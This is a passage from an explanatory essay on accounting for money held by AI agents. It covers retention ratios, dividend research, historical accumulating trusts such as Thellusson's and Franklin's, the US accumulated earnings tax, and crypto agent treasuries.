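Market prices can also overstate an agent's gains. Many of the tokens that Yu and colleagues found in agents' treasuries had total market values of less than $10 million. Selling a large holding of such a token would push its price down, so the agent's owner would receive less than the gain on paper.

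### Payments that reach the owner by another route

Some distributions are recorded as costs. Suppose $5,000 of the agent's costs was a consulting fee to a company that the translator also owns and that did no work. The true costs are then $25,000, earnings are $35,000 and distributions are $8,000. The agent still kept $27,000, but its retention ratio is 77% instead of 90%.

If the translator did check difficult passages for the business, a fair wage for that work is a cost. The accountant can compare the fee with what a stranger would charge and count only the excess as a distribution. An agent can also make a distribution without sending its owner any money. If it buys him a sofa with the business's cash, he has consumed part of the earnings, just as if he had withdrawn the money and bought it himself.

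An agent's payment to a stranger may be a loss rather than a business expense or a distribution. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* describes a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, which meant to send someone a small tip in February 2026. The bot reported that it instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars. An accountant should record that transfer as a loss because the owner never chose who would get the money.

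The table applies each change separately to the original ledger. The first two rows after the original ledger contain mistakes, and the others correct or extend it.

| Change to the ledger | Retention ratio | Retained earnings as a share of capital | Share of growth from earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 18% | 57% |
| Accountant counts the $20,000 contribution as revenue | 94% | 32% | 100% |
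| Accountant counts a $50,000 loan as capital | 90% | 14% | 28% |
| Translator pays $4,000 of the agent's bills himself | 88% | 16% | 49% |
| $12,000 of costs was reinvestment | 93% | 25% | 66% |
| $10,000 unrealised gain counts as earnings | 92.5% | 24% | 65% |
| $5,000 of costs was a payment to the translator | 77% | 18% | 57% |

### The retention ratio in bad years

The retention ratio is calculated from one period's earnings, so it changes quickly when an owner starts or stops taking money out. It doesn't depend on the amount earned, so an agent that earned $10 and kept it all has a ratio of 100%.

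It also breaks down when an agent loses money. Suppose that in the following year the translator's agent takes in $20,000, spends $30,000 and again pays him $3,000. The formula gives

(−10,000 − 3,000) / −10,000 = 130%,

as if the agent had kept more than everything it earned, when in fact it earned nothing and paid him out of capital. A very small profit is nearly as bad. If the agent had earned $1,000 and paid out $3,000, the ratio would be −200%.

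Adding several years together usually solves the problem. Over the two years, the translator's agent earned $20,000 and distributed $6,000, so it retained 70%. A longer period reduces the effect of one bad year, but changes in the owner's behaviour take longer to show up.

### Retained earnings and the companies that pay dividends

Retained earnings as a share of capital reflects many years of decisions. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2006) found in *Dividend policy and the earned/contributed capital mix* that this share also helps predict which American industrial companies pay dividends. An earlier version of their study, *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* (2004), gives figures for listed companies from 1973 to 2002. In a typical year, 3.6% of companies with negative retained earnings paid a dividend, compared with 13.7% of those whose retained earnings made up less than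 a tenth of shareholders' equity and 81% of those whose retained earnings made up at least nine tenths.

DeAngelo and colleagues found that companies with a higher earned share of equity were more likely to pay dividends, even after controlling for size, profits, growth, debt, cash and whether the company had paid a dividend the year before. They used these controls because large, profitable companies might have more retained earnings and also pay more dividends. For a company of median size on the New York Stock Exchange, raising the earned share from 10% to 90% increased the estimated chance of a dividend from about 50% to more than 80%.

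They explain this by how managers get money. Outside investors examine a company before buying new shares, and they offer a low price if they expect managers to waste the proceeds. Retained earnings don't face that check, so shareholders press for dividends as the earnings pile up. DeAngelo and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the 25 industrial companies that paid the most in dividends between 1950 and 2002 had kept the money instead. Even if the money had earned nothing after inflation, cash would have risen from 6% to 51% of the median company's assets.

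Shareholder pressure may not be the whole explanation, since older companies also tend to run out of good investments. Either way, a high share of retained earnings in equity doesn't prove that owners receive nothing. The median share among those 25 companies was 97%, yet together they had paid out $1.6 trillion. An agent with a high share may also have been profitable for a long time while paying its owner regularly.

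Retained earnings' share of a fund also rises as the fund ages. They make up half of the woman's fund after nine years. If she changes nothing and the fund keeps earning 8%, they will make up three quarters after 18 years, although her retention ratio will have been 100% throughout. New contributions lower the share. If the translator added $100,000 on the last day of the year, the share would fall from 18% to 11%, even though the agent had earned and kept the same amount.

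Companies distort the ratio of retained earnings to equity in ways that agents could repeat. When a company buys back its own shares, its equity falls but its recorded retained earnings do not, so the ratio looks too high. When it issues a stock dividend, accountants move part of its retained earnings into contributed capital, so the ratio looks too low. Many companies also have negative retained earnings. DeAngelo and colleagues found that the proportion of industrial companies in this position rose from 11.8% in 1978 to 50.2% in 2002.

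An agent's cash balance can't replace the full calculation of retained earnings. A company may hold a lot of cash because it has just sold shares, or little because it has spent its profits on factories. In the 2004 study, the correlation between cash as a share of assets and retained earnings as a share of equity was zero in the median year.

### Growth net of contributions

Growth net of contributions is the easiest measure to calculate when records are poor, because it needs only the opening capital, the closing capital and the owner's contributions. But it can't distinguish high earnings from high retention. An agent that earns 27% and keeps everything grows at the same rate as one that earns 54% and pays out half.

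The growth rate also depends on when contributions arrive. If the translator's $20,000 arrived on the last day of the year, the agent gained $27,000 on $100,000, or 27%. If it arrived on the first day, the agent gained the same amount on $120,000, or 22.5%. For an owner who adds money every month, the accountant should weight each contribution by how long the agent had it.

### Company accounts, broker records and blockchains

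A company's annual accounts are the best source for separating earned from contributed capital, because they list retained earnings, money from shareholders and dividends. However, they usually include reinvestment in research and software among the costs, which makes it hard to identify. They also cover the whole company, so if an agent manages only the spare cash, its results are mixed with those of the rest of the business. The accounts also contain little information about who made a decision. For example, the directors formally decide on the dividend, even if they approve a recommendation from software without reading it.

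Broker records contain more detail about individual decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Robinhood's customers can watch a live feed of the agent's activity and a running total of its profits and losses. The agent has to show a preview of certain trades and wait for approval, according to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money on your credit card*. Trades that need approval fall outside agent-managed capital as defined here, so a record of approvals would let a researcher separate them from the rest. Finder adds that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did.

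Customers delegate differently on other platforms. Customers of Public, another brokerage, approve each agent once, before it starts. Users of SoFi's Composer set trading rules in advance, and Coinbase's customers cap the size of trades. Two brokers could therefore record identical purchases even though one customer left the choice to an agent and the other chose the rule that produced the purchase.

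The broker holds only part of the evidence. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* explains that Robinhood doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, and customers' data falls under the AI provider's terms once it leaves Robinhood's systems. Working out why an agent made a trade could require records from both the broker and the AI provider. The broker also may not know what the customer pays for the agent, so its profit figure can be too high.

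Even a complete record of trades would show only who chose each purchase, not when the owner last confirmed or changed her standing instruction.

Public blockchains record every transfer from a wallet, and anyone can read these records. But they don't reliably show whether a transfer paid a supplier, the owner or another of the agent's wallets, and they don't include bills that people pay through banks.

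Blockchains also give the weakest evidence about who made each decision. Four of the ten projects Yu and colleagues surveyed had public wallet addresses, but even for those, they couldn't tell whether software had made the transactions or a person had signed them by hand. They suggest that projects could publish signed logs linking each decision to a trade, or run agents on secure hardware that can prove which program was responsible. Either would help establish that an agent made the choice, but not how closely its owner was watching.

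### Whether regulators or statisticians identify these accounts

No statistical agency or financial regulator appears to publish figures on agent-managed accounts. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) had to use indirect signs that economic activity was passing to AI agents, such as the share of firms that use AI and the number of industrial robots. There are not yet any globally comparable data on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it.

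A British rule on transaction reports comes closest to recording who made an investment decision. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires an investment firm to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that chose to buy or sell. Each algorithm needs its own lasting identifier, so a regulator could in principle group all the trades that one algorithm chose. The rule comes from European law, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) gives market surveillance as the reason for identifying algorithms.

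The British rule applies only when the firm trades for itself or has a client's authority to choose investments. If a customer connects her own agent to a brokerage account, the agent is outside the firm, and the rule does not require the firm to identify it. The rule also does not distinguish between an AI agent and a simple program that buys the same shares every month.

*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to tag automated orders with an identifier from the stock exchange. A later SEBI circular extended the system to all brokers from 1 April 2026. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if they send more than a set number of orders per second. The tag therefore covers fast trading programs that use no AI, and an investor who built an AI agent could avoid registering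 it by keeping its orders below the limit.

American regulators have to address who is responsible before they can count anything. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, notes that securities laws often assume an identifiable human made a decision and stayed in control of what followed. In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about agent trading. According to Finder, they asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

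None of these rules would let a regulator calculate a retention ratio, because they cover orders and trades, and the ratio depends on owners' deposits and withdrawals. Brokers that keep agents in separate accounts already have most of the missing information. They could report each account's deposits, withdrawals, realised gains and unrealised gains for the year, and a statistical agency could add these up without knowing what any agent had bought. The totals would still exclude the agents' running costs and any money they held elsewhere.

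## Comparing agents with companies, trusts and foundations that keep their earnings

If brokers did report those figures, many agents might turn out to keep everything they earn. That alone would not make them unusual, since most young companies pay no dividends and a few trusts have accumulated income for decades or even centuries. Whether an agent's retention ratio is surprising depends on how it compares with theirs. Their histories also help explain why no such fortune has grown without limit.

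### Berkshire Hathaway and ordinary companies

Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran for six decades, last paid a dividend in 1967. According to Reuters' *Berkshire profit rises, cash soars to record* (2025), it held a record $381.7 billion in cash shortly before Buffett stepped down. Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Hathaway's Abel Vows Firm Will Thrive Beyond Buffett* (2026) reports that his successor, Greg Abel, will continue to pay no dividend as long as each dollar of retained earnings is reasonably likely to create more than a dollar of market value.

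Suppose investors want 8% a year from a company. A retained dollar that earns 10% a year forever is worth 0.10 / 0.08 = $1.25 to them, so they gain by leaving it there. A dollar that earns 5% is worth only about 63 cents, so they would be better off with the cash. Under Abel's test, whether the company should keep its earnings depends on what it can do with the money, while the woman's instruction is to reinvest all income regardless.

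Berkshire's size has made the test harder to pass. Buffett struggled to find things to buy in his last years as chief executive, and the company has made no huge acquisition since it paid $32.1 billion for Precision Castparts in 2016. Abel has described the cash as "dry powder" (Stempel, Reuters, February 2026). Holding cash passes the test only if the company eventually finds a better use for it.

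Berkshire also returns money to shareholders by buying back its own shares. The Business Times' *Berkshire ramps up buybacks under new CEO Greg Abel* (2026) reports purchases of $9.6 billion between July and September 2026. A buyback is a distribution because the cash goes to the shareholders who sell. Berkshire therefore retained 24% of its operating profit of $12.71 billion, or 57% of its net earnings of $22.11 billion, which include unrealised gains on shares. A year earlier it had bought back nothing and retained 100% on either measure. Counting only dividends would give a retention ratio of 100% in both periods.

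Many of Berkshire's owners have endorsed its policy of keeping its earnings. In 2014 a shareholder proposed a dividend, and holders of the cheaper Class B shares voted against it by about 47 to 1. A shareholder who wants cash can sell a few shares to another investor.

Many companies without Berkshire's record also pay no dividend. Fama and French, in *Disappearing Dividends* (2001), found that the proportion of listed American companies paying a cash dividend fell from 66.5% in 1978 to 20.8% in 1999, partly because many small, fast-growing companies with low profits had joined the stock market. A young company that earns $1 million and has $3 million worth of good projects must raise $2 million to fund them all, and would have to raise more if it paid a dividend. Companies usually start paying when they earn more than they can invest well, which fits DeAngelo and colleagues' finding that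 dividend payers tend to be companies whose capital is mostly earned. An agent-run business that keeps all its earnings in its third year therefore behaves like most companies of its age.

### Jensen's argument about cash that managers keep

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers often keep money their shareholders should receive. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company funds every project that earns at least what investors require. If a company generates $100 million and such projects cost $60 million, its free cash flow is $40 million.

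Managers may prefer to keep the $40 million because running a larger company brings them more power and often more pay. If they invest it at 5% when investors require 8%, the investment is worth only $25 million. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies had plenty of cash and kept spending it on exploration that earned too little. They also bought businesses they knew nothing about, as when Mobil acquired the owner of the department store chain Montgomery Ward.

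Jensen thought debt and takeovers could force companies to pay out their free cash flow. A board can cut a dividend at any time, but lenders can take a company to court if it misses an interest payment. If a company borrows $400 million at 10% and gives it all to shareholders, it must then pay $40 million a year in interest, which its managers can no longer waste. If they still waste other money, an outsider can buy the company, replace them and sell what they should never have bought.

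One reply is that cash lets managers fund good projects as well as bad ones. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf argued in 1984 that outside investors know less about a company than its managers do and may offer too little for new shares. A company without savings might then pass up a project that would make its existing shareholders richer. Heavy debt also makes a company more likely to fail in a bad year.

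The evidence on what companies do with spare cash is mixed. *The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings* (Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues, 1999) found little sign that excess cash led to much more investment or many more acquisitions in the short run. Companies used up their excess cash mainly to cover losses, which suggests that it served as a reserve. But *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford, 1999) found that cash-rich companies were more likely to attempt takeovers and that these takeovers destroyed value. Berkshire is sometimes cited as a counterexample to Jensen, but it became famous because it invested so well, and companies that hoarded cash and invested it badly are less well known.

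Software has no salary to raise, so it lacks one of the motives Jensen described, but the company that supplies it may still have that motive. If the woman's agent comes from a firm that charges 1% of assets a year, the firm loses $800 a year in fees for every $80,000 the agent pays out.

### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in trust after providing for his widow and children. His trustees had to use all the income to buy land until his three sons and six grandsons, including twins born after his death, had all died. Three of his male descendants would then divide the fortune. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) notes that nobody alive when he died could receive the accumulated money.

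The size the fortune might reach alarmed people. A report of the first court case estimated that it would exceed £19 million if the trust lasted 70 years and earned 5%, and other estimates were much higher. Thellusson's family sued to overturn the will within nine months. In 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but ruled it legal. He then introduced a bill to stop others from copying it. One supporter warned that so much property in one person's hands would endanger the state. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3.

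The Accumulations Act 1800 allowed a person to order trustees to save up income for only one of four periods:

- the life of the person who set up the trust;
- 21 years after that person's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at the time of the death;
- the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income as an adult.

If an instruction broke this rule, the income went to whoever would have received it without the instruction. At 5% a year, £600,000 would grow to about £1.7 million in 21 years, far less than £19 million.

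The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, which lasted until 1856. In 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, less than when the trust began. If it had compounded at 5% a year, it would have reached about £10.7 million by 1856. Historians have blamed lawyers for the shortfall, with good reason. The litigation lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost roughly £150,000.

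But legal fees cannot explain the whole gap. Even if the trustees had paid all £150,000 on the first day, the remaining £450,000 would have grown to £8 million at 5%. The estate never earned 5%. It brought in nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, about 3.3% of its value, and only about £22,000 a year by 1831. Administration, poor investments or both must have absorbed most of the money the trustees were supposed to add to the capital.

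England removed the limit on accumulation for most new trusts in 2009. The Scottish Law Commission also had doubts about Scotland's limit. It considered the fear of huge landed estates out of date, and thought the better reason for limits was "dead hand" control, in which the dead restrict what later generations can do with property. It proposed letting courts change a trust's purposes if circumstances had changed enough. The woman's standing instruction would also raise the problem of dead hand control if it stayed in force after her death.

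### Benjamin Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen at 5% interest. According to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017), he expected each fund to reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century. He expected this sum to grow 131-fold as well, to £4,061,000.

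Franklin's forecast was about $18 million for each city in dollars of his time. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, put the Boston fund at about $4.5 million after 200 years, a quarter of the forecast. She gave only $520,000 for Philadelphia, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* explains that this was the city's share of a $2 million fund, and that Franklin had left the rest to the state. The whole Philadelphia fund therefore reached 11% of his forecast.

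Philadelphia's problems came mostly in the first century. Its fund grew by about 3.2% a year until 1907, when it held $172,350. The Franklin Institute, a science museum, received $133,076 of that. The remaining $39,000 grew to $2 million by 1990, or about 4.8% a year if nobody added or withdrew money, which is close to the rate Franklin had assumed.

Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation* blames borrowers who defaulted in the mid-19th century. The apprenticeship system Franklin had in mind also died out. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, adds that the managers in both cities failed to keep the money lent out and that courts had to step in to stop abuses.

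Of all these precedents, Franklin's gifts most resemble a fund under a standing instruction. The money compounded for two centuries after his death, under a succession of managers. But Franklin set two dates on which people had to decide how to spend it. Philadelphia first chose to spend its $520,000 on promoting tourism, but after a public outcry, a panel recommended a different use.

### Payout rules for foundations and Norway's oil fund

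American law sets a minimum payout for private foundations, which usually get their money from one donor, family or company. Each year a foundation generally has to spend about 5% of the value of its investments on grants and reasonable running costs. If it falls short, it owes a tax of 30% of the missing amount, and a further 100% if it still doesn't pay out in time.

A foundation that earns 8% and pays out 5% of its assets has a retention ratio of 37.5%. If it earns 4%, it has to pay out more than it earned, and its capital shrinks. The payout rule uses the value of assets, so nobody has to decide which costs count as reinvestment. That decision was the hardest part of calculating earnings for the translator's agent.

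Most foundations seem to make their required payouts. The IRS's *Excise Taxes Reported by Charities, Private Foundations, and Split-Interest Trusts* (2024) lists $17.9 million in tax on undistributed income for 2023. At a rate of 30%, that implies about $60 million in missing payouts, which is what a single foundation with $1.2 billion would have to distribute in a year. However, a foundation can meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no minimum payout of its own, where the money may keep accumulating.

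Norway saves its oil revenue in a state fund, and since 2001 the government has aimed to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. It assumed a return of 4% until 2017 and has since assumed 3%. The fund holds roughly 20 trillion kroner, so a 3% return allows spending of about 600 billion kroner a year. The government can spend more in a recession, and parliament votes on the budget every year, so the owners' representatives regularly decide how much to spend.

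The Norwegian rule also shows that the retention ratio does not account for inflation. Suppose the fund earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 2%, and the government spends 3% of the fund. The retention ratio is 40%, but the fund can buy no more than before. An agent that kept 40% of its earnings under those conditions would also only keep up with inflation.

### The accumulated earnings tax, step by step

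The nearest legal test of excess retention is an American tax on companies that keep more earnings than they reasonably need. It is meant to stop shareholders from avoiding income tax by leaving profits inside a company. Suppose a family-owned factory that makes machine parts has $500,000 in taxable income this year, pays 21% corporate tax and keeps the remaining $395,000. The IRS's *Certain Technical Issues* (2023), a manual for tax examiners, sets out most of the following steps.

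1. Check whether the tax applies. The statute, reproduced by Justia, covers companies with any number of shareholders. It exempts tax-exempt bodies, certain foreign investment companies and personal holding companies.
2. Estimate how much cash the company needs for daily business. Examiners usually start with the Bardahl formula, named after a 1965 court case, which covers the costs of one operating cycle. The factory takes 73 days, or a fifth of a year, to turn cash into parts and collect payment for them. Its operating costs are $2 million a year, so it needs $400,000.
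3. Add other reasonable needs. These include expansion, buying another business, repaying debts and preparing for a lawsuit or the loss of a major customer. The factory has a written plan to buy a $300,000 machine, which brings its needs to $700,000.
4. Compare those needs with what the company already had. The factory began the year with $1.1 million in cash and similar assets, after subtracting short-term debts. It therefore had no need to keep any of this year's earnings. Money already tied up in buildings and machines does not count, because the company cannot readily pay it out.
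5. Decide whether the company kept the money to spare its shareholders income tax. Keeping more than it needs is enough to establish this unless the company proves otherwise. Loans to shareholders and investments unrelated to the business are further evidence.
6. Calculate the tax. The examiner subtracts dividends and any earnings the company needed to keep, then applies a rate of 20%. The factory paid no dividends and needed none of the $395,000, so it owes $79,000. Most companies can accumulate a total of $250,000 before the tax applies.

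The shareholders will still owe income tax if the factory pays out the money later. The factory could have avoided the $79,000 tax by distributing the $395,000 or by documenting plans to buy more machinery. Plans for $800,000 of machinery would have required $100,000 of this year's earnings and reduced the tax to $59,000. Plans for $1.1 million would have eliminated the tax.

A company's reasonable needs have no upper limit, and the IRS accepts that a company may pay for its entire expansion out of retained earnings instead of borrowing. The accumulated earnings tax therefore applies to idle cash and unrelated investments, and a business that spends all its profits on growing may never owe it. An agent that spent everything it earned on new copies of itself would retain 100% of its earnings, but would have a strong argument against owing the tax because the money paid for expansion.

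A separate tax applies to personal holding companies, which have few owners and earn mainly investment income. Madeo (1977), in *The Accumulated Earnings Tax*, explains that Congress began taxing them separately in 1934 so that nobody would have to prove why a company had kept its earnings. If the woman's fund were a company, it would probably be a personal holding company.

### How often the tax bites and how companies defend themselves

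Proving a company's purpose has been difficult from the start. The 1913 law applied only to companies that shareholders had used fraudulently to escape tax. Congress removed the word "fraudulently" in 1918 because fraud was hard to prove, but ten years later a congressman complained that nobody was administering the law. In 1938 Congress shifted the burden of proof to companies. It softened the law in 1954, after critics argued that fear of the tax was forcing small businesses to pay out money they needed.

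Congress has also taxed retained profits regardless of why companies kept them. According to Madeo, it introduced a 10% tax in 1917 on profits that companies neither used in the business nor lent to the government, then repealed it the next year. A broader tax on undistributed profits, introduced in 1936, was gone by the end of the decade.

Madeo found 67 cases under the 1954 law that reached the Tax Court by mid-1976, or about three a year. In the 59 with enough information to analyse, 27 companies (46%) avoided the tax entirely, 26 paid it for every year in dispute and six paid it for some years. Many disputes end in a settlement before they reach court, so these figures don't measure how often examiners raise the issue or how much money companies pay out to avoid the tax.

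The IRS later used the tax so rarely that many accountants had never seen it applied, and in practice it pursues only small private companies, although the law also covers large ones, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Lack of Cash to Pay a Dividend Does Not Exempt Corporation from* (2016). The Florida Bar's explanation is that shareholders have more influence over dividends when a company has few owners.

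Enforcement may have increased since Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, which made it more attractive to leave profits in a company. The Tax Adviser's *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax?* (2022) cites two petitions that companies filed with the Tax Court in 2021 and its writers' experience. This evidence is thin and comes from people who advise companies on tax.

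Their main advice is to write plans down before an examiner asks for them. In one of their examples, a company with $100 of accumulated earnings sets aside $40 for a dividend, $25 for an operating cycle and $35 for acquisitions it is already investigating. If it also holds shares or bonds, it should record how they serve the business, for instance by paying for a planned expansion.

A company needs more than vague intentions to justify keeping its earnings. Journal of Accountancy describes the case of Haffner's, which lost because it had no specific plan for its money. The appeals court held that one discussion with an accountant did not amount to a plan. When the IRS formally alleges excess accumulation, a company normally has 60 days to explain why it kept the money. If it backs its reasons with facts, the IRS has to disprove them in the Tax Court. A company that never carries out its plan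 will find the next accumulation harder to justify.

### Which restraints would weaken for software

The table compares what limited accumulation in each case with how the same restraint might work on an AI agent.

| Precedent | What limited it | With an AI agent in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | Few large investments worth buying, then buybacks under a new chief executive | Weaker, since software can consider many small investments and never retires |
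| Jensen's oil companies | Debt and takeovers | Takeovers work only if control of the agent is for sale |
| Thellusson's trust | Low income, administration and lawsuits | Administration gets cheaper, but heirs can still sue |
| Franklin's gifts | Bad loans, few suitable borrowers and fixed payout dates | Bad loans do the same damage |
| Private foundations | The 5% payout rule | Unchanged, if a foundation owns the money |
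| Small private companies | The accumulated earnings tax | Weaker, since software can write plans at almost no cost |

A change of manager gives owners a natural moment to reconsider a policy of keeping earnings. Berkshire bought back no shares in Buffett's last year in charge, then bought back $9.6 billion worth in Abel's third quarter. When one AI agent takes over another's standing instruction to reinvest, nobody has to discuss whether the policy still makes sense.

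Berkshire struggles to find things to buy partly because its managers have limited time. If it spent its $356.9 billion in cash on companies worth $100 million each, it would have to find, check and buy about 3,600 of them. No chief executive could do this, but many agents working in parallel might. They would still need companies that earned enough to be worth buying, so using agents would help a large fund invest its money but wouldn't guarantee a good return.

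All four periods in the Accumulations Act would mean the same thing for an agent-run trust as for any other. Three depend on the lives of the people who set up the trust or stand to benefit from it, and the fourth is 21 years after a death. The woman's death would bring in executors and heirs, who might want the money if they knew about the fund.

Paperwork is a weaker restraint. In a few minutes, an agent could have written Haffner's a detailed plan for every dollar. Examiners would then have to compare its plans with what it bought over the following years, which the current rules already allow.

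### Whether perpetual companies already pose the same question

One could object that indefinite reinvestment is not new. For centuries, companies have been able to outlive their founders, replace their managers, keep their policies and retain all their earnings. If that were enough to take over an economy, some company or trust would probably have done it by now. After 200 years, Franklin's gifts had reached a quarter of their target or less.

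The objection to the argument from immortality is convincing. The compound-interest calculations behind the forecasts for Thellusson's and Franklin's trusts were roughly right, but both trusts fell far short because they didn't earn the assumed return or lost money along the way. DeAngelo and colleagues' figures suggest that successful companies have mostly ended up paying their owners. Software's immortality wouldn't prevent such losses and payouts, so anyone who forecasts that agent-managed capital will take over needs to explain why agents would avoid them.

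But the objection assumes that the old restraints will stay as strong. Several of them depended on people running out of time, making mistakes or charging for their work, and AI could reduce all three. Agents might also remove the regular occasions when people reconsider. Berkshire's directors can change its policy at any meeting, and Norway's parliament has to pass a budget every year, but nobody has to look at the woman's fund.

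Even this difference is smaller than it seems. Many people who own Berkshire shares have never voted on a dividend and rarely think about the company's cash. Like the woman, they rely on being able to get their money out when they want it.

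## Reading the accounts of agents that already hold money

Some AI agents already trade crypto tokens, run shops or sell services to other programs. The most detailed evidence about their money comes from crypto projects, because anyone can look up the balance of a public wallet. Yu and colleagues used public wallet records to compare what agents' treasuries earned with how buyers of the projects' tokens fared. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third works at Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Their employers would benefit if investors trusted such agents, but most of the researchers' findings are discouraging.

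The researchers began with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and classed 1,035 as trading or investment agents. They picked ten of these to study closely, favouring large projects of different kinds, so the ten don't represent the rest. To measure profits, they used a group of 11 projects that overlapped with the ten and had known treasury wallets on the Solana blockchain. The tokens of these 11 projects had 925,323 holders, counting each wallet as one holder.

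### Treasury gains and token holders' losses

A treasury mostly held a mixture of other projects' tokens, while the public held the project's own token. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were up by $34.3 million in total and the token holders were down by $191.7 million. The agents' tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highest prices. Solana's main currency fell by 54% from peak to trough during the study, so the agents' tokens did much worse than the market around them.

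These totals seem to show agents growing rich at their owners' expense, but they come largely from different projects.

| Project | Treasury | Token holders combined | Average per holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | Gain | −$4.5 million | −$14 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | Gain | −$166 million | −$16,614 |
| Zerebro | Gain | +$8.4 million | +$38 |
| Truth Terminal | Loss | +$24.1 million | +$84 |

Aiccelerate DAO had only about 1% of all holders but accounted for roughly 87% of their combined net loss, and a single wallet there lost $56.7 million. The DAO's treasury never held more than $172,000. ai16z had by far the largest treasury among the agents whose peak balances Yu and colleagues list, and its holders lost little on average. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders as a group gained, although the median holder lost a cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that nothing reliably passes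 a treasury's results on to token holders.

Most of the holders' gains and losses came from trading with one another. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion, while the holders who lost money lost about $2.4 billion. The treasuries' $34.3 million is small by comparison. Early buyers sold to later buyers at high prices, and the later buyers would have lost money even if every treasury had paid out all its profits.

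The totals are also less exact than they look. Yu and colleagues give two figures for the holders' peak combined profit, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. Their method counts a transfer between two wallets as a sale and a purchase, even if the same person owns both wallets.

### Whether token holders own the treasury

The retention ratio depends on who the owner is, and buying a project's token doesn't necessarily make the buyer an owner of its treasury. A token might give its holder a legal claim on the assets, a vote on how to invest them, or only something to resell.

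Suppose a treasury earns $1 million and sends $400,000 to the founders' company, which provides nothing in return. If the founders legally own the treasury, the $400,000 is a distribution and the retention ratio is 60%. If the token holders own it and never agreed to the payment, the $400,000 is a loss. Earnings are then $600,000, and the retention ratio is 100% because none of that reached the owners.

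Market prices suggest that many token buyers were not paying for a share of the assets. At their peak, all ai16z tokens together were worth $2.72 billion, or $118 for every dollar in its treasury at its largest. For Axelrod, another trading agent, the same figure was more than $10,000. Established crypto lending and trading services sell for less than a dollar per dollar of assets they hold, though most of those assets belong to customers.

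Yu and colleagues suggest that projects could let holders exchange tokens for a share of the treasury, pay regular distributions or buy tokens back. Each would tie holders' returns to the treasury's results through payments an accountant could count. Without such an arrangement, the holders' $191.7 million loss doesn't show that the treasuries kept money belonging to the holders.

### Trying to calculate a retention ratio for ai16z

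ai16z became popular in late 2024 as a DAO, a fund run by its members' votes, with a trading agent as its main attraction. It took the name ElizaOS in January 2025. Its treasury held $22,963,939 at its peak and $138,957 on 30 November 2025, a fall of 99.4%.

Yet Yu and colleagues report that the same treasury had a large profit three months later. Counting transfers as sales may explain part of this. For example, if the project bought a million tokens at $1 each and moved them to another wallet when the price was $10, the calculation would record a profit of $9 million, although nobody had sold anything. The treasury may also have sold tokens at a real profit and then sent the money elsewhere.

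If the wallet started out empty, its whole history has to satisfy

contributions + earnings − distributions = $138,957.

Many combinations fit. The amounts in this table are invented, except for the balance they all lead to.

| Contributed | Earned | Distributed | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000,000 | −$4,861,043 | $0 | None, since it lost money |
| $5,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $14,861,043 | −49% |
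| $50,000 | $20,000,000 | $19,911,043 | 0.4% |
| $50,000 | $88,957 | $0 | 100% |

Each of these treasuries could also have held $23 million at some point, if the tokens it owned rose sharply before it sold them or their prices collapsed. The peak and the final balance therefore leave the ratio completely open. To settle it, an accountant would need five kinds of flow:

- money and tokens that came from founders, token buyers or other projects;
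- what the treasury paid and received in each trade;
- transfers to other wallets that the project controls;
- running costs such as developers' pay and computing, including bills that someone paid through a bank;
- payments to the owners, including any money spent on buying back the project's token.

The accountant could find most of the trades on the blockchain, but would need someone at the project to explain the rest. The accountant would also have to leave out the project's own token, which was one of the treasury's three largest holdings.

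Transfers to the project's other wallets matter most for the size of the treasury. If the project moved $20 million to a wallet that nobody has linked to it, the 99.4% fall is mostly an error caused by leaving that wallet out of the count. If it paid the $20 million to the treasury's owners, ai16z paid out more than many other agents did. Yu and colleagues' data don't show which happened.

### Whether software made the trades

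Of the ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined closely, only three actively traded with their own or pooled money. Two put customers' money into lending and similar products that pay a return, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

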